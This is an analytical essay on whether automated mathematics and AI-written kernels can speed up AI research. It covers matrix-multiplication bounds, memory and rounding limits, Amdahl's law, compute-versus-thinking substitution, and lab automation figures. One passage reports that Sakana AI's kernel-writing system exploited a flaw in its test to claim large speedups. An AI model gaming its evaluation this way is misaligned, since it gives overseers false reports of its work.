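The matrices in large language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. At n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes n³ = 10¹² multiplications. The table shows the factor by which each method would reduce that number if its hidden constant were 1.

| Method | Exponent | Promised saving at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen | 2.81 | 6-fold |
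| Record before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | 330-fold |
| OpenAI and Pass | 2.25 | 1,000-fold |
| Sun, if correct | 2 | 10,000-fold |

A 1,000-fold saving on matrix products would exceed almost every other gain in the history of the field. But the new method helps at this size only if its constant is less than 1,000 times that of the schoolbook method. If the constant were a million times larger, the two methods would break even at n = 10⁸. A single matrix of that size, with 10¹⁶ entries at two bytes each, would take up 20 petabytes. Engineers could not use the old record method either, despite its theoretical 330-fold saving, because its constant was too large. One commenter quoted by thezvi suggested that the October bound might have more real-world impact than anything else in the release, but had not found a case where the method was faster in practice.

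An algorithm's exponent is a poor guide to how much it saves at a given matrix size, as Sun's paper shows. The paper claims the best conceivable exponent, but its exact scheme for matrices with 1,024 rows takes 278,921,216 multiplications, only about 1% fewer than the 282,475,249 in ten rounds of Strassen's 1969 method. These counts leave out additions.

### Memory, rounding and chips

Even Strassen's method, whose constant is small, rarely helps in training. One obstacle is the time a chip spends moving numbers. NVIDIA's H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and moves roughly 3 × 10¹² bytes a second to and from its main memory. At those rates, multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ operations, takes 1.1 milliseconds when n is 8,192. One round of Strassen's method saves an eighth of that, or 0.14 milliseconds, but adds 18 additions of quarter-size matrices. If each addition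 reads two matrices from main memory and writes one back, at two bytes per number, the chip moves an extra 1.8 billion bytes, which takes 0.6 milliseconds. The matrices would need about 36,000 rows before the round saved time overall. Programmers can lower this threshold by merging the additions with the multiplications, but each round still saves at most an eighth.

Chip design puts new algorithms at a further disadvantage. NVIDIA's chips have special units that multiply small blocks by the schoolbook method and add up the results in the same step. Additions outside these units run more than ten times slower. A new algorithm therefore has to beat the schoolbook method on hardware that designers have spent years optimising for that method.

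Rounding is the other difficulty. Engineers often train with numbers that keep only two or three significant digits. If a and h are 1,000 and b and f are 0.001, the top right entry of the product, af + bh, is 1 + 1 = 2. Strassen's method computes this entry as a(f − h) + (a + b)h. With three digits, f − h rounds to −1,000 and a + b rounds to 1,000, so the result is −1,000,000 + 1,000,000 = 0. Entries in real matrices seldom differ this much in size, and one or two rounds of Strassen's method usually do little harm, but the errors grow with each round. The theorems about ω assume exact arithmetic, so this problem doesn't arise in them.

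### When a lower bound saves work

As with step-size schedules and optimisers, a proof that nothing better exists can end a search. Mathematicians proved in 1971 that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes at least seven multiplications. For three-by-three matrices, the best known method, from 1976, uses 23. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that 23 is the minimum when the entries come from the number system with only 0 and 1, which ends the search there. The best lower bound that holds for every field is still 19, so a method that uses 22 multiplications could still exist for ordinary numbers.

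OpenAI's lower bound would save theorists from searching for exponents below 9/4, but engineers weren't searching for them. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the bound is 5 × 10⁸ multiplications, which still allows a 2,000-fold improvement on the schoolbook method. For four-by-four matrices, the bound is 12 multiplications, while the best known schemes of Strassen's kind use 48.

A lower bound on data movement is more useful, because moving data takes much of the time. In 1981 Hong and Kung proved that if a chip's fast memory holds S numbers, the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices must move at least about n³/√S numbers in and out of it. Engineers can compare their programs with this limit and stop optimizing when they get close. An automated prover could search for similar limits on newer chips, which have several levels of memory and can move data while they compute.

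### AlphaEvolve and measured speed

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the system makes further changes to the best ones. The score can be the number of multiplications or the running time on a real chip.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than using Strassen's method twice. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46, but it assumes that xy equals yx. That assumption fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so his method can't be applied recursively to blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks and has an exponent of about 2.79. It saves 2% of Strassen's multiplications for every two rounds of halving, and memory and rounding remain obstacles.

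The same system saved training time when it optimised for measured speed. Google uses programs called kernels (unrelated to the kernel models described earlier) to carry out single operations on its chips. A matrix kernel cuts large matrices into tiles that fit into fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shape. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing tiles that made one important kernel 23% faster on average. Google DeepMind reported that this cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. If "23% faster" means that the kernel did 23% more work per second, the kernel had previously taken up about 5% of training time. The compute-equivalent gain is about 1.01, far below Muon's 1.1 to 1.4. But Google could use the rule immediately, and the optimisation took days instead of the months that engineers would have needed.

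AlphaEvolve didn't need a theorem about memory traffic, because the measured time already included delays from slow memory access. But a tile rule tuned to measurements on one chip may work poorly on another, whereas Strassen's identity holds on every chip.

### FlashAttention and AI-written kernels

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids much of the reading and writing to main memory by rearranging the attention computation. The usual program computes all n² scores, writes them to main memory, and reads them back to form the averages. But each average is one sum divided by another, and a program can build up both sums block by block. FlashAttention loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, adds the block's contribution to the two sums, and moves on to the next block, so it never stores the full table of scores.

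In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, FlashAttention did about 13% more arithmetic than the usual program because it recomputes some scores instead of storing them. But it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data to and from memory instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. A researcher who ranked the two programs by their number of operations would have picked the one that takes nearly six times as long. The method needs only a few lines of algebra, and the hard part was noticing that memory was the bottleneck.

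AI systems now do some of this work. AlphaEvolve made one implementation of FlashAttention 32% faster. In January 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, described a system that keeps training a language model on the problem it is trying to solve. In a public kernel-writing contest, the system's kernels were up to twice as fast as the best earlier entries. Like writing proofs, writing kernels suits AI because a computer can score thousands of attempts. But the scoring has to be sound. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced AI-written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones, then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the test.

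Better kernels can save only a limited amount of time. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model used about 40% of its chips' peak arithmetic speed, so perfect kernels and perfect communication between chips would have made that run at most 2.5 times as fast. To go further on the same chips, engineers would have to reduce the amount of arithmetic. For matrix products, that would take a scheme that saves more multiplications per round than Strassen's, needs few extra additions and tolerates rounding. Finding such a scheme for a given block size is a precise problem that an AI system could work on today, but the theorems about ω don't show whether one exists.

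## Experiments, computing power and the limits on a speed-up

Suppose that automated mathematics makes every derivation and proof in AI research free and instant. If that work used to take a share m of the researchers' time, and everything else takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of at most

1/(1 − m)

Automating mathematics could make research at most 1.11 times as fast if mathematics takes a tenth of the time, and at most twice as fast if it takes half. Computer designers call this limit Amdahl's law. A version of it has already appeared at Anthropic, where human review became the slowest step as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

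Nobody seems to have published m for a leading AI company, but a tenth is probably too high. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's agents into six phases devised by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Some design and analysis is mathematical, but most of the list isn't. This is the simplest argument against premise 5, that nothing else becomes the limit on progress, and it fits Hilton's view that formal results are not the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences.

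However, the bound assumes that the other work stays the same, and a good theory could remove some of it. Suppose a project has one week of mathematics and nine weeks of experiments. If an AI system did the mathematics instantly, the project would take nine weeks. If the mathematics also produced a formula that made two-thirds of the experiments unnecessary, it would take three. Hyperparameter transfer works like this, because it replaces trials on the full-size model with trials on a small model, which need less computing power. The speed-up therefore depends more on how many experiments a theory replaces than on how many hours of mathematics an AI system saves.

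### How easily thinking replaces experiments

Economists describe AI research as a process with two inputs, experiment compute K and thinking L, which can come from people or from AI. A standard formula for the resulting research effort is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually caps research effort. The table shows how much research effort grows as thinking increases, with compute fixed and γ equal to one half.

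| Increase in thinking | σ = ½ | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with 1 − γ in place of m. The ceiling rises from 2 when σ is 0.5 to 16 when σ is 0.8, so a large speed-up is possible even if compute and thinking are complements.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes. This version of the model gave σ = 2.58.

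The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute, where an experiment is a training run about as large as the company's biggest model. Because models kept growing, the price of such a run rose faster than wages. Spending still shifted towards these runs, which suggests that companies couldn't replace them with more thinking. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

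These two estimates are very far apart, and 27 yearly observations from four companies aren't enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, so the number of large experiments each company could run never changed in their data. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the error could badly distort the second estimate. The paper suggests giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

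A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team guessed that the programme would be about five times as fast with ten times the compute, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. If σ is 1, and ten times as much of both compute and thinking makes research ten times as fast, this guess implies that ten times the thinking alone would make research only about twice as fast. A theory that made each unit of compute ten times as informative would make it about five times as fast, because it would have the same effect as ten times the compute.

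Whitfill and Wu's second version has a place for such a theory. They write the number of large experiments that a company can run as

x × (research compute / training compute)

The value of x is 1 if researchers must test every idea at full size, and 1,000 if they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size. Whitfill and Wu keep x constant, so it doesn't affect their conclusions, but a theory that predicted scaling exponents would raise it. In this model, raising x from 10 to 100 would help research as much as having ten times the chips. After that one-time gain, though, the company would again need more compute to go faster. Some failures appear only in large models, as MiniMax found with linear attention, and these limit how high x can go.

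### The case that compute need not block acceleration

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI algorithms at an accelerating rate without additional hardware. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to the idea, but he doesn't think it necessarily rules one out. Researchers can learn more from a fixed number of chips by testing ideas on smaller models, choosing their experiments more carefully and stopping the bad ones sooner. They can also run more experiments of a given kind as algorithms become more efficient. Whitfill and Wu point out that this efficiency gain doesn't help if the experiments have to keep up with the best models, since better algorithms improve the experiments and the best models equally.

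The low ceilings in the table also depend on a company's starting balance of chips and researchers. For a laboratory with today's chips and one slow researcher, setting both σ and γ to one half would imply that hiring a thousand people could at most double the pace, which is absurd. Nobody knows whether real laboratories have the right balance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and laboratories' staff two- to threefold. If so, thinking may be getting scarcer relative to compute, which would leave more room for AI to help.

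In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that, once AI has automated all AI research, more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Forethought argues that these forecasts don't depend on a growing supply of text, because software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data.

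The arguments about smaller and better-chosen experiments seem right, and a theory of training should help researchers design such experiments. But the forecasts assume AI that can do every part of research, so they don't show how much a theorem prover would achieve by itself.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues studied when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their calculation starts from the fact that ideas get harder to find. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency each roughly tripled every year, so keeping up the pace takes about three times the effort for every tripling of efficiency. Without more people or chips, better AI has to provide that extra effort.

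The paper measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling training compute adds about 7.1 points, and the paper assumes that tripling efficiency adds the same. To triple research productivity over 7.1 points, each point has to raise it by

ln 3 / 7.1 ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. Above that figure, progress accelerates without outside help. For a rough idea of the real figure, the paper compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers have reported working four times as fast with Claude. Since ln 4 / 16 is 0.087, that is about 9% a point. The paper concludes that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it is getting stronger.

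The comparison rests on uncertain estimates. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be past it. But the paper describes the fourfold speed-up as very likely an overestimate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast. Even a twofold speed-up over 16 points would be only about 4% a point, below both thresholds. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

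Automated mathematics looks small on this scale. If mathematics is a tenth of the work of research, automating all of it raises productivity by 11%, but only once. The loop requires a 15% gain from every additional point.

Nor does a better method always raise capability straight away. In an extreme example from the paper's appendix, capability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips. The largest past gains, from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, depended on scale in a milder way, and a theorem that improved a scaling exponent would too.

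The October 2026 model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deliberately leaves out experiment compute, so it can't test premise 5. It does include another limit, the duplication of work across parallel projects, which means that doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The same limit would apply to thousands of AI mathematicians working on the same few conjectures about training.

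### Better methods without a theory

AI could also improve training as engineers always have, by trying things and keeping what works. This is the main rival to the argument that better theory would speed up AI progress, because it could make progress much faster without improving our understanding of deep learning.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this on the NanoGPT speed-run, the contest in which Muon first became known. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had together made the training run 33 times as fast, an average gain of 4.4% each. Muon's factor of 1.35 accounts for about 9% of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so at least one idea with a theoretical origin contributed well more than the average improvement.

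METR estimated from interviews that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, with most of those hours spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a version of the program that people had already optimised heavily, and let each spend up to $10,000. The agents found some improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the agents started from a program with few easy gains left. Still, this is direct evidence that trial and error by AI can quickly reach diminishing returns.

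AI looks better in company tests. The evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes how much Claude can speed up code for training a model. In optimisation tests of this kind, AI models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours, according to company reports cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but they often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic also writes that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later.

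Faster training code is valuable, but it usually performs the same calculation in less time. Researchers can judge it just by timing it, as with the kernels that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google. Success at this is little evidence that AI can find a training method that lets a model learn more from each operation. Testing such a method fairly may require a large training run.

### How much of their research laboratories have automated

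In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The scale, from Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. That share was less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and none of it is fully autonomous.

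To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic therefore used its own product to assess its own work, and nobody outside the company has the records needed to check the results.

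The index doesn't measure speed either. If the 26% of tasks took 26% of the time and now took none, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of 1.35 times. The actual speed-up could be lower because people still supervise these tasks, or higher because they also get help with most of the others.

OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, come closer to showing what happens to individual tasks. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. The agents' success rates on tasks that researchers gave them, as judged by an AI classifier, rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

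According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam takes the OpenAI data as evidence that AI can automate only short pieces of research. That is a fair reading of the tasks that needed help, but it is less reliable as a forecast, because the success rates were rising and Naam himself warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

OpenAI also says that compute limits its progress and may do so more as other bottlenecks disappear. Some evidence for this came in August, when new security rules restricted where researchers could run experiments on its Astra models. Within a week, those models' share of the chips had fallen by 59%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were scarcer than ideas.

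### What changed in late 2026

METR then studied Anthropic from the inside and reached a stronger conclusion. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in progress that began in late 2025, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Noahpinion notes that the report relies on an internal capability index and other private data, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

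Google's leaders have made similar claims. The blogger therandomarchivist's post *2027* reports that Sergey Brin said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later, Sundar Pichai said AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases. The post also says OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. These statements fit METR's report, but executives have obvious reasons to make them.

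Many forecasters now expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks most of them are correcting for not having believed what the laboratories had been saying. According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the path of mathematics, because both reward enormous persistence in collecting easy gains. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

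Patel's comparison works best for improvements that a small experiment can check, and much less well for those that show up only in large runs. The late-2026 evidence as a whole makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't link that speed-up to theorems about neural networks. The speed-up the companies describe is mostly in coding, running experiments and fixing infrastructure.

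### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Researchers working on chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use growing amounts of compute, mainly search and learning, eventually did much better.

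The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so a 1.4-fold gain like that from the optimiser Muon is worth less than three months of growth. This might raise doubts about whether a theory of optimisers is worth the effort, but a company can use a better optimiser as well as more compute.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. For example, people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, instead of leaving them to learn this from data. He also objected to the cost of ever more computing. The machine learning researcher Max Welling added that compute can't replace good assumptions when data are scarce. This matters more now that companies are running short of training text.

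Sutton's examples are mostly about knowledge of a task, such as how chess masters think. Learning mechanics is about how to use compute well, and μP and the Chinchilla rule both became more useful as models grew. So the bitter lesson is a good argument against building a theory of grammar into a language model, but only a weak argument against studying how language models train. Marcus goes further than Brooks or Welling, arguing in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that human-level AI needs new ideas and that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control. He may be right about the coding, but the new ideas needn't come from theorems, just as the Transformer didn't come from one.

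### Signs that theory caused a gain

If training becomes much cheaper in the next few years, people will disagree about whether theory was responsible. The easiest thing to check is whether theorists published a number, such as the exponent of a new architecture or the best weight decay for a given model size, before anyone ran the experiment. A derivation that appears afterwards may be correct without having reduced the cost. Laboratories that want to keep their methods secret could deposit a time-stamped prediction with an outside evaluator.

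The number of experiments behind each adopted improvement should also fall. Experiments per researcher would be the wrong measure, because a theory that made small experiments more informative might lead people to run more of them. Experiments per researcher reached a record at OpenAI in August 2026, but available compute was also at a record, so this is weak evidence that researchers were relying on trial and error. A laboratory could report how much compute it uses to test ideas for each doubling of training efficiency, and how accurately its small runs predict the loss of large ones. If that accuracy improved sharply after a new theorem, x would have gone up, and theory would be the obvious explanation.

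A controlled trial would be more convincing. A company could give several teams the same chips, coding agents and target, and let half of them use an automated prover and a library of results about training. The difference in compute-equivalent gain would measure the value of the mathematics. To separate the effect of the theorems from that of general mathematical skill, some of the other teams could use the same AI system to design experiments but not to derive anything. The trial would cost far less than one large training run if the models were small, but it would then miss gains that appear only at scale.

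Finally, a theory's predictions should fail when its assumptions don't hold. Kosson and colleagues tested μP this way and found that the standard explanation applied only to the start of training. If a new optimiser works equally well when the conditions of its theorem don't hold, the theorem probably doesn't explain why the optimiser works, even if the theorem led someone to try it.
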